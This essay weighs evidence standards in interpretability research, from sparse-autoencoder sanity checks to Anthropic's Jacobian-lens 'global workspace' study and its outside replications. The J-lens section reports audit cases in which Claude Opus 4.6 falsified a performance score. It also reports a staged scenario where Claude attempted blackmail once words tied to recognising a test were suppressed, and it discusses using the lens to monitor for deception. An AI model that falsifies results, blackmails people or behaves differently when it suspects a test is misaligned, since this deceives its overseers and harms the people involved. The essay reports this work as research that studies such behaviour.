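*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) left the trained language model unchanged and randomized parts of the autoencoder. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which contains each feature's direction. One baseline fixed the encoder at random values, and another did the same with the decoder. In a "soft-frozen" baseline, the decoder's directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. If the usual measures depend on whether an autoencoder has found meaningful directions, a fully trained one should score much higher than these baselines.

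For Gemma-2-2B, with a dictionary of 73,728 features, it hardly won at all:

| Measure | Baseline | Full training |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the activations explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These baselines are less random than they sound. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. Suppose training would like to move a random direction $r$ to a meaningful direction $t$ at right angles to it. The soft-frozen rule allows

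$$v = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,t,$$

which has a similarity of 0.6 with $t$, or about 30 times the typical chance value. The autoencoder can therefore learn a good deal while staying "near" its random start. The other two baselines keep one half entirely random, but the other half still learns from 500 million tokens. And since the language model itself is trained, a random direction in it can carry real information, much as random directions in BERT had strongest examples with clear patterns.

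The features may still be meaningful despite the close scores, but researchers can't use these measures to tell whether full training has found better directions than a heavily restricted version of it. To test that, they need data for which they know the right answer.

Korznikov and colleagues made such data by combining 3,200 known features in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. In the more realistic version, where some features were far more common than others, all four kinds of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%.

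An autoencoder can explain so much with so few of the right features partly because common features dominate the total. With the frequencies the researchers used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, so an autoencoder can do well on average by finding those and approximating the rest. Many of the features it missed were very rare, and the rarest appear about once in 300,000 samples. Missing them may matter little for most purposes, but it would matter to someone searching a model for a rare but dangerous behaviour.

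The frequencies are only part of the explanation, though. When all 3,200 features were equally common, three of the four autoencoders still explained about 67% of the variance, and one of these recovered just three features. The fourth recovered 99.9% of them. A reader who saw only the explained variance could not tell how many features an autoencoder had recovered.

### Explanations as statistical estimates

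The dead salmon in the famous brain scan was also a null baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses it to argue more generally that researchers should treat an explanation as an estimate, like the estimated effect of a drug in a clinical trial, and report its uncertainty and which alternatives they have ruled out.

For this to make sense, an explanation has to predict something. The paper proposes to judge an explanation $e$ by its average error over a range of questions about the network:

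$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(a(q),\, s_e(q))\big].$$

Here $q$ is a question, $a(q)$ is the model's actual response, $s_e(q)$ is the response the explanation predicts, and $D$ measures the difference between the two. The distribution $\mu$ determines which questions count. For the Dallas diagram, one question might be what the model would answer if someone suppressed the Texas features. An explanation could have a small error on questions about Dallas and a large one on questions about other cities, so researchers have to state which questions they mean.

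Researchers could still choose questions that favour their own explanation. The paper accepts this and asks only that they disclose the choice. It also asks them to report every explanation that fits about equally well instead of picking one arbitrarily, since more data won't help if the questions can't be used to distinguish between two explanations.

The right null baseline depends on the claim. Researchers can randomize all of a network's weights except its word representations to learn whether a pattern was already present in those representations. To test a claimed connection between inputs and labels, they can shuffle the labels, as Adebayo and colleagues did with saliency maps. Several such tests need only one extra pass through the network, so the computation required is a poor reason to omit them.

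One objection is that better methods will solve these problems without any new statistical framework. The paper replies that many improvements so far, such as random baselines, were themselves statistical remedies, which researchers introduced one case at a time. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't show that researchers also need the general formula. The paper itself says authors needn't write the formula out, provided they could say what each part of it is.

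It also warns against measuring one quantity and making a claim about another. For example, researchers might show that they can read a concept from a network's activations, then report that the network computes it. A narrower confidence interval would not justify that conclusion.

### When a precise number measures the wrong thing

Olah and Jermyn make this mismatch their main objection to quantitative work in interpretability. They describe papers in which researchers define a metric, say it corresponds to some property of interest, and then measure it rigorously. Such a paper can have many line plots with error bars without testing its weakest step, the assumption that the metric tracks the property. Olah and Jermyn call this cargo-cult science, Richard Feynman's term for research that copies the outward forms of science.

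Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that the statistician Francis Anscombe published in 1973, illustrates a weakness of quantitative checks. All four have almost the same means, standard deviations and correlation (about 0.82). When plotted, one is a loose cloud around a line and another is a smooth curve. In the third, all the points but one lie exactly on a line. In the fourth, all but one have the same horizontal position, and the remaining point creates the whole correlation. The statistics are correct for every dataset, but anyone who used them to picture a cloud around a line would be wrong about three of the four.

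Their other example comes from Anthropic's own work on training sparse autoencoders. The standard penalty on activity keeps growing as a feature becomes more active. The team tried a penalty based on the tanh function, which levels off, so it penalizes activations of 5 and 10 almost equally. The summary statistics looked very promising. The team realized that these statistics were misleading only later, when people inspected the features.

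Bricken and colleagues spent considerable time looking for a single number that would show whether an autoencoder was working, and found nothing satisfactory. A measure based on total information, which seemed principled, generally did not correlate with how interpretable the features appeared. Metrics can also underrate a feature. The activity of one feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, had a correlation of only 0.38 with the output of a program meant to recognize such text. The team believes the correlation was low mostly because the program also accepted other strings, such as hexadecimal numbers, which have their own feature.

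Chiaburu and colleagues compared several standard measures for autoencoders trained on vision models, including reconstruction error, sparsity and the similarity of the images that activate a feature. The measures did not correlate with one another or with the researchers' own description score, which they had checked against human judgements. If interpretability is a single property, at most one of these measures can track it closely. It may instead have several parts, with each measure capturing one of them. Either way, a good result on one measure is little evidence of a good result on another.

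This is a strong case against trusting an unvalidated metric, but a weaker case for selected examples. The plots that reveal the differences between Anscombe's datasets show every point. A plot of only three well-chosen points from each dataset could have been as misleading as the correlation. The example is therefore a reason to show all the data, or a random sample of it, rather than any single summary. Similarly, the team caught the problem with the tanh penalty by inspecting what the autoencoder produced, but they could have inspected it as selectively as someone choosing examples for a gallery.

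Olah and Jermyn would keep quantitative measures, but they think that in a young field these should grow out of qualitative work and be treated with scepticism at first. Each kind of evidence has helped correct the other. People who inspected features found the fault in the tanh statistics, and experiments with random networks showed that a list of clean-looking features proves less than it seems to.

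### Whether tables and error bars can persuade too much

If images can make readers overconfident, numbers might too. Nguyen's account of seductive clarity covers simple metrics. Olah and Jermyn suggest a social reason, which is that familiar formats such as line plots are easy to defend because scientists treat anyone who uses them as at least doing science. That may be true in a mature field, where researchers know what their measurements mean, but interpretability researchers have had little time to learn this.

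Error bars are especially easy to misread, because they usually cover only the variation between samples. Suppose researchers want to know $\theta$, the share of features that are truly interpretable, but their test measures $m$, the share that look interpretable. With $n$ sampled features, the expected squared error of their estimate is

$$(m - \theta)^2 + \frac{m(1-m)}{n}.$$

A larger sample reduces only the sampling error. Suppose 90% of features look interpretable but only 60% are. With 100 features, researchers might report 90%, give or take 6 points. With 10,000, they might report 90%, give or take 0.6 points. Both estimates are about 30 points too high, but the smaller error bar gives readers less reason to suspect it.

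Researchers can also cherry-pick numbers. If two equally good autoencoders are compared on six independent measures, each has a 98% chance of scoring higher on at least one. A paper that reports only the measure on which its own method scored higher could show impressive results even though the method is no better.

Still, there is no direct evidence that tables make readers of interpretability research overconfident. In the closest experiments, Dragicevic and Jansen found that adding a chart to a text made it no more persuasive. It is also easier for other people to show precisely where numbers go wrong than where galleries do. Heap and colleagues ran the standard score on a random network and got a definite result that cast doubt on the score. It would have been harder to say how beautiful a random network's gallery must be to undermine a trained network's.

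### Which check fits which claim

In their guidelines for auditing interpretability research, Lan and colleagues recommend remedies for common failings: random or complete samples for cherry-picking, null baselines for missing sanity checks, and interventions for causal claims. They also warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. That risk is greatest when a study passes a check that doesn't match its claim.

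| Claim | Suitable check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Most features in this dictionary are interpretable | Blind ratings of a random sample, across the activation range | Whether the network learned or uses them |
| This description fits this feature | Predictions for new inputs, including weakly active ones | Whether the feature was there before training |
| The network learned this feature | The same method on a network with random weights | Whether the network uses it |
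| This method finds a network's true features | Artificial data with known features | Whether real networks resemble the data |
| The network uses this feature | Interventions on the feature | Whether another explanation fits as well |

In their survey of superposition, Shi and colleagues arrange claims about features on a similar scale, from saying that a feature is present to explaining what the network computes.

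*Towards Monosemanticity* is more convincing than most articles because it combines several of these checks. For the Arabic script feature, Bricken and colleagues measured how often the script was present when the feature was active, and showed that removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. They also found a closely matching feature in a second model trained from a different random start. But they picked this feature for convenience. Jermyn's blind ratings cover the typical feature, though they don't show that the model uses any particular one.

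## Feature browsers, interactive figures and outside replication

Readers usually have to rely on researchers to describe the features that an article leaves out. Some articles now come with a *feature browser*, a public website where anyone can look up a unit or feature, including those the article never mentions. The argument against polished articles depends on readers being unable to see enough of the omitted cases to correct for a favourable selection, which is less plausible when they have a good browser.

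### What a reader needs to see

Readers need a way to draw features at random to judge whether a gallery is representative. Even a small sample can correct a badly wrong impression. If 10 out of 20 random features make sense, the 95% interval for the share that make sense in the whole dictionary runs from about 30% to 70%, which excludes both "nearly all" and "hardly any". The raters who compared SoLU neurons with ordinary ones spent a minute or two on each, so checking 20 features would take about half an hour.

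A random sample of features has to be drawn from a set that includes the ones nobody could explain. If a browser leaves these out, a sample from it will contain only the successes. Automated labels cause a different problem, because a language model will usually label a feature even if it has no clear meaning.

For each feature, the reader also needs examples from its whole activation range and the percentage of text on which it is active. This percentage is an underrated check on the feature's label. If a feature labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" were active on 2% of all text, the label would have to be incomplete, because much less than 2% of text is about the bridge.

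Browsers meet these needs to different degrees. OpenAI Microscope, which opened in 2020, covered the units in the main layers of several vision models, so visitors could sample units at random. But it showed optimized images and strongly activating photographs, which told visitors little about weaker activity. The browser that accompanied *Towards Monosemanticity* also included examples from lower intervals of each feature's activation range. Neuronpedia, which was still adding tools in 2026, hosts features from many open models and gives each feature its own page.

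### One feature page

Feature 97076 on Neuronpedia comes from the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma-2-2B. Another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, labeled it "detector" using a method called "np_max-act". Judging by its name, the method used the feature's maximum activations.

The page gives the feature's density as 0.229%, measured on 16,384 passages of 128 tokens each. That is about 2.1 million tokens, so the feature was active on roughly 4,800 of them. A gallery of 20 examples would cover 0.4% of those cases.

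The density also casts doubt on the label. The word "would" makes up roughly 0.229% of English text, and "detector" is far rarer. A reader can therefore infer, without seeing any examples, that the feature must also be active on much other text, perhaps weakly.

Two further lists show which words the feature directly makes more or less likely to come next. It suppresses "detector" most (−1.41), followed by variants such as "Detector" and "detectors", possibly because a word seldom follows itself. Someone who saw only the label might expect the feature to promote "detector" instead. It promotes an odd mixture of words, including "SequentialGroup", "Nau" and "enrolled", none with a score above 0.53. The lists leave out indirect effects through later layers, which could matter more for a feature in the first layer.

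The page can display "No Known Activations" where the examples belong. That can't be literally true of a feature with this density, so the examples may have failed to load.

### What a browser can't settle

Browsers tend to put the strongest examples first, so a visitor who leaves after a few seconds has seen only those. Checking whether "detector" is accurate requires some arithmetic and a rough idea of how common words are. What a feature or neuron appears to mean can also depend on the text it is run on. Neuronpedia ran this feature on a general collection called the Pile, and neuron 221 in BERT seemed to mean three different things in three collections. A rare feature that is active on one token in 10 million has about an 81% chance of never appearing in 2.1 million tokens.

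Most readers will probably never open a feature browser, but they can still benefit from the few who do. Casper compared the opening images in *Feature Visualization* with random ones, and his readers didn't have to repeat the comparison. Published accounts protect small shareholders in roughly the same way. Few of these shareholders read the accounts, but an analyst who finds something wrong has an incentive to tell everyone.

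Even a complete catalogue of features would not show that the method behind it is sound. Someone could fill a browser with accurate descriptions of the features that Heap and colleagues found in randomized networks. A visitor who sampled them fairly would rightly find most of them interpretable, but would learn nothing about what training does.

### Cherry-picking with a data explorer

A browser can also make cherry-picking easier, since anyone can search a large feature dictionary for "deception" and post a picture of the most alarming result. Researchers have studied the same problem in public data explorers, where people choose a country or a share price, adjust the dates and post the chart.

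Nadib, Kogan and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrail Selection in Line Charts to Contextualize Persuasive Visualizations*, tested a remedy. They take it from earlier research that free exploration allows people to cherry-pick, deliberately or not. Their own experiment is about *guardrails*, which are comparison lines that the explorer adds to a chart automatically so that nobody can view or share the chosen item alone. In a preregistered study, 500 people saw persuasive charts about COVID-19 or share prices. Some charts had no guardrails. Others had five extra lines, which the researchers chose in one of five ways:

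- percentiles of the whole dataset, such as the 5th and the 50th
- real items that stayed close to those percentiles
- a typical item from each of five clusters
- items similar to the chosen one, such as neighbouring countries
- items drawn at random

All five kinds of guardrail did better than none. People judged more accurately where the chosen item ranked in the dataset, felt they had more of the context, and trusted the chart more. The percentile and cluster methods helped people judge rank the most, and similar items increased trust the most. Random items, which the researchers included as a naive baseline, did surprisingly well.

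The accuracy result is the most useful here because a viewer's answer about rank can be right or wrong. Higher trust is harder to interpret. A chart with context deserves more trust than one without it, but someone still chose the main line to make a point, and a guardrail that only increased trust would help that person persuade viewers.

An interpretability article could use the same idea by printing five random features beside each one it discusses. If half of a dictionary's features were unclear, five random ones would include at least one unclear feature 97% of the time. If only a tenth were unclear, the chance would be 41%. Readers would see the context without visiting a browser. It might not work as well, though, because features don't share an axis the way lines on a chart do. A reader can see at once that Sweden's line is above Norway's, but comparing a feature for bridges with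 one for semicolons takes more thought.

### How the Jacobian lens works

Anthropic's July 2026 work on a "global workspace" in Claude is a good test of how well outsiders can check an interactive article. It includes schematic drawings, an interactive figure and many experiments, and other researchers tried to reproduce it almost immediately. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that Claude keeps a small set of representations that many parts of the network can read and use. The name comes from a neuroscience theory of a shared channel connecting the brain's specialized systems.

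They found these representations with a new method, the *Jacobian lens* or J-lens. At each position in a text, a language model holds a long list of numbers that every layer updates. For a given layer, the researchers calculate how a tiny change to each number would alter the numbers in the final layer, both at that position and at later ones. This table of effects is called a Jacobian. They average it over positions and over a thousand passages:

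$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{passage}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the model's state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, written as a list of numbers. To read this state, the method multiplies $h_{\ell,t}$ by $J_\ell$ and then applies the model's own final step, which converts numbers into scores for words. The result is a ranked list of the words that such a state tends to make the model say, now or later. An older method, the *logit lens*, skips the multiplication.

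For example, the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" leads Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer "8". In the middle layers, the lens gives "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

Each word has its own direction in the model's activations. Gurnee and colleagues use *J-space* for the states that can be made by combining a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations.

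### Illustrations, readouts and experiments

The first two figures in the article are drawings, described in their captions as "stylized illustrations". They show what the researchers mean by terms such as "broadcast" and contain no measurements. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a short summary for a wider audience, reuses the first drawing and its caption.

The interactive figure shows real lens readouts for a prompt that Gurnee and colleagues chose, as they chose the others in their galleries. The prompt asks Claude to count to five and introspect. Readers can move through every position and layer, and they find "halfway" and "done" among the top words as the count proceeds. Gurnee and colleagues warn that readouts are noisy in roughly the first third of the model, and that some lists make no sense to them even in the later layers. They have "not characterized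 this systematically", so readers don't get even a rough success rate, such as the one-in-four rate that Lindsey and colleagues reported for attribution graphs.

Neuronpedia's *Jacobian lens* partly makes up for this by letting visitors try the method on an open model, Qwen. The page introduces the lens with the spider question, on which it works, but visitors can then try prompts that nobody selected for them. They can't do this with Claude, because Anthropic has not released its weights.

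The experiments provide most of the evidence. In the simplest ones, the researchers swap one word's direction for another's and check whether the answer changes to match. When they replace "spider" with "ant", Claude answers "6", the number of legs an ant has. They illustrate each experiment with a clear success and then report the results over many trials.

| Experiment | Illustrated example | Over many trials |
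|---|---|---|
| Swap an unspoken intermediate step | "spider" to "ant" changes 8 legs to 6 | Worked on 70% of 50 prompts in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in Haiku 4.5 |
| Make the same swap in different questions | "France" to "China" changes the capital, language and continent | Worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength |
| Remove words related to being tested | Claude attempts blackmail in a staged scenario | 13 of 180 runs, compared with 0 of 180 before |

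The second row shows how much better an example can look than the overall result. The France swap works every time in the figure, but across all trials at normal strength, such swaps failed more often than they succeeded. Swaps also worked most reliably for countries and did poorly for number words. The full article gives the rates and discusses the failures. Anthropic's summary describes the France and spider swaps without rates and explains why the France result is what one would expect of a workspace. A reader of the summary could easily think that the swap nearly always works.

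The summary is also bolder than the results when it describes Claude without its J-space as having "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". Gurnee and colleagues report that multi-step reasoning fell to near zero under the heaviest version of the intervention, and that performance on translation, summarization and several other tasks dropped sharply. But Claude's scores on a broad multiple-choice exam hardly changed, and its mathematics scores fell much less when it could write out its working.

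The strongest experiments include controls that a gallery could not provide. Swapping any direction related to a concept might change the answer, whether or not that direction is in the J-space. To test this, the researchers used another method to find a representation of each intermediate concept, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part explained only 10% to 15% of the representation's variance, but swapping it changed the answer on 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for the outside part. When they also prevented the outside part from altering the J-space later on, the success rate of swapping the outside part fell to 6%. This is good evidence that the J-space has a special role in these tasks, and it doesn't depend on anyone finding the readouts persuasive.

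The audit cases are closer to a set of illustrative examples. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 falsified a performance score while the lens showed "manipulation" and "realistic". Gurnee and colleagues present six such scenarios, and in all six the lens displayed words that fit the misconduct or the model's suspicion of a trick. To use the lens for monitoring, people would also need to know how often such words appear when nothing is wrong. If "fake" appeared in 60% of deceptive transcripts and 5% of honest ones, and one transcript in a thousand was deceptive, only about 1 in 84 transcripts containing "fake" would be deceptive.

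### Four claims and a replication

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on a draft and published their responses as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote the most useful commentary for judging the evidence. He separates four claims and gives a verdict on each.

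- *Scientific*: models have a "cognitive space" where they store some intermediate results. Nanda is persuaded, and thinks this is by far the most interesting claim.
- *Methodological*: the logit lens and the J-lens can both find this space, and the J-lens is better. He is persuaded.
- *Pragmatic*: the J-lens is useful in practice, for example in audits. He is somewhat persuaded. He expects it to suggest hypotheses well but to produce many false positives.
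- *Philosophical*: the space is analogous to a global workspace. He offers no strong opinion.

This is a good way to read any ambitious article, because a reader impressed by the evidence for one claim can otherwise carry that confidence over to the next. Anthropic's title states only the fourth claim, which Nanda says the least about.

Nanda and two junior researchers also applied the method to Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, and he writes that they replicated the core claims. The individual results were more mixed:

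| Test on Qwen | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Swapping what the model reports | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
| Intermediate words in another language; typos | Replicated |
| Word associations | Low scores, but Nanda counts it as a success after reading examples |
| Facts that require two steps | Inconclusive |
| Planning rhymes; arithmetic | Failed |

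On the two-step facts, swapping the intermediate concept seemed at first to have some effect, but swapping the answer itself always had a larger one. Nanda had already worried that, for questions such as the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might represent "Paris" as roughly "France" plus a direction for capital cities. Changing "France" would then change the answer even if the model never worked out the country as a separate step. He suspects that the Qwen questions were too easy to show whether the model took that step.

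Gurnee and colleagues have better evidence for Claude that swapping the intermediate concept does more than insert part of the answer. That swap worked in earlier layers than swapping the answer did, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. If it had worked only by inserting part of the answer, both swaps should have taken effect at about the same depth.

Nanda says the rhyme and arithmetic replications may have failed because his team made mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model. Either could be right, but a supporter of any claim could say the same after a failed replication. The safest reading is that the method finds something real in a second family of models, but that two of the more striking results have not yet been reproduced there.

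Nanda also doubts the interpretation of the blackmail experiment. The researchers removed directions for words such as "fake" and "scenario", which may have only made Claude less likely to *write* those words. A model that writes that a situation looks like a test may then behave differently because it has read its own remark, so the intervention might have worked by changing what Claude wrote rather than by suppressing any unspoken recognition of the test. He still expects a real effect in the same direction, because Claude never attempted blackmail in the original runs, even when it had not mentioned a test.

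Nanda's team also found that certain Chinese tokens, with meanings such as "what does this mean", appear in Qwen's readouts when a sentence is ambiguous. Nanda says he chose the printed sample completions by hand, and he also reports how often the effect occurred over 50 runs per prompt. He calls the finding preliminary. Qwen is open, so anyone can check for the same tokens.

Replicating the method takes little work or computing time. Anthropic released code, and Nanda found that a coding agent could implement the lens fairly well from the article. The method works almost as well with ten passages as with a thousand. On a model with 397 billion parameters, his team needed about an hour on eight processors. This ease of replication helps readers more than another interactive figure would, because sceptics can choose the model and the questions.

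### What the lens is bound to find

Several critics asked whether the method itself guarantees some of the results. Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study the possibility of minds in AI systems, raise this question about broadcasting. Gurnee and colleagues report that later parts of the network amplify J-space directions much more strongly than ordinary ones. But the lens selects directions that strongly affect what the model will output, and such directions are likely to have large effects inside the model too.

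These commentators accept that some representations in Claude are unusually accessible for reasoning and report, but they are less sure that these representations form one connected system. Representations useful for arithmetic and others useful for fiction might each influence the output by separate routes, and the lens would find both. Readers can't tell from the article's drawing of a single shared space whether the representations are connected or separate.

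Erik Hoel makes a broader version of this objection in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective. He argues that the J-lens measures how much an internal state disposes the model to say something, so the states it finds are unsurprisingly ones the model can report. He also thinks it follows naturally that the model uses these states in reasoning and in varied tasks.

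Hoel is right about the reports, and Gurnee and colleagues say they expected some such relationship by construction. His objection is weaker against the swaps. The direction for "ant" is defined as one that makes the model more likely to say "ant", which doesn't imply that adding it will make the model say "6". It could have made Claude say "ant" or had no effect. The same goes for the language experiment, in which replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed Claude's answers about a Spanish passage but not its ability to continue the passage in Spanish.

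Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) later showed in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that the lens favours "coherent" features, roughly those along which small disturbances grow strongly and consistently. The averaging step gives some intuition for this. A direction that raises a word's score by 3 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 3 in the other half has an average effect of zero, so the lens would miss it. The lens would find a direction that always raises the score by 1. Ostrow and colleagues say that this preference accounts for the earlier empirical results, but they take no position on whether it has anything to do with a workspace.

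The J-lens shows only some representations, much as an author shows only some features, but its selection is built into the method. Even a browser of every J-lens readout would leave out whatever the lens can't detect, including many concepts without a single-token name. "Blackmail", for instance, appears only as the fragment "black".

Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the workspace theory, read the draft while it could still be revised. They thought that a capacity of about 25 concepts looked too high and that several words for one idea might have been counted separately. Gurnee and colleagues then had Claude read lists of unrelated words, and found that the workspace held only about six of them at any moment, with one or two in any single layer. Anthropic's summary still gives the capacity as "a few dozen concepts". The neuroscientists also asked for evidence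 that concepts enter the workspace abruptly, and the published version includes a new experiment on ambiguous inputs that partly provides it.

### From Claude to "language models"

One of the article's cleanest images, a grid comparing the J-space in every pair of Sonnet 4.5's layers, shows three sharp blocks. The researchers interpret these as early processing, the workspace and preparation of the output. They add that the change is more gradual in some models, with blocks inside blocks, and that showing only a subset of the layers makes the divisions look sharper than they are.

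Hoel objects that the article shows the sharp three-block pattern only for Sonnet 4.5. He cites someone else's analysis of open models in which the three blocks don't appear, though he admits it is not an exact replication. Nanda's grid for Qwen supports a milder form of the objection. Nanda sees similar squares, but they are less clean, and he counts four or five bands. The three-block picture is probably a tidy example of a messier pattern. Leaving out detail made the figure look more decisive, as it did in the experiment where Xiong and colleagues averaged data into fewer groups.

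Most of the other evidence doesn't depend on this grid, so the swap results would still hold if the blocks were found in only one model. But the title refers to language models in general, and its claim may not apply to small ones. In *J lens a failed replication on GPT 2*, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens in all 11 layers tested. It ranked the correct answer 11,184th in the first layer tested, and the rank reached single digits only in the last. Fitting the lens on 150 passages instead of 30 made essentially no difference.

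Part of that result is unsurprising, because Gurnee and colleagues value the J-lens for finding intermediate steps and report that it is worse than the logit lens at predicting the next word even in Claude. The post also reports that the J-lens lost on the task where the theory predicts it should win, which is more damaging. But GPT-2, a 2019 model, can do much less reasoning without writing anything down, so it may have few intermediate steps to find. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know whether smaller models have a workspace at all.

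None of these outside tests can check what the article reports about Claude. Someone who doubts the readouts from the Opus 4.6 audit can only ask Anthropic for more of them. Replication on Qwen makes it more credible that the method works, but readers still have only the researchers' account of the particular cases that alarmed or impressed them.

Readers also seem to have taken away more than the article claimed. In *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI*, written for IBM, Bergmann (2026) observes that both favourable and hostile commentators often took Anthropic to be saying that its models are conscious, although Gurnee and colleagues explicitly take no position on subjective experience. Bergmann does not quantify how common this reading was. The vocabulary is a likelier cause than the artwork, since a plain PDF with "global workspace" in its title would have invited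 the same reading.

Hoel partly blames the presentation. He mentions the "beautiful figures" and the publicity, and worries that when the science is unclear, press releases and "pretty graphics" will determine what the public believes. He also complains that the article is too big for a critic to respond to all of it promptly. It discloses far more than most papers do, but readers have to search through at least 88 figures to find the success rate for the France swap.
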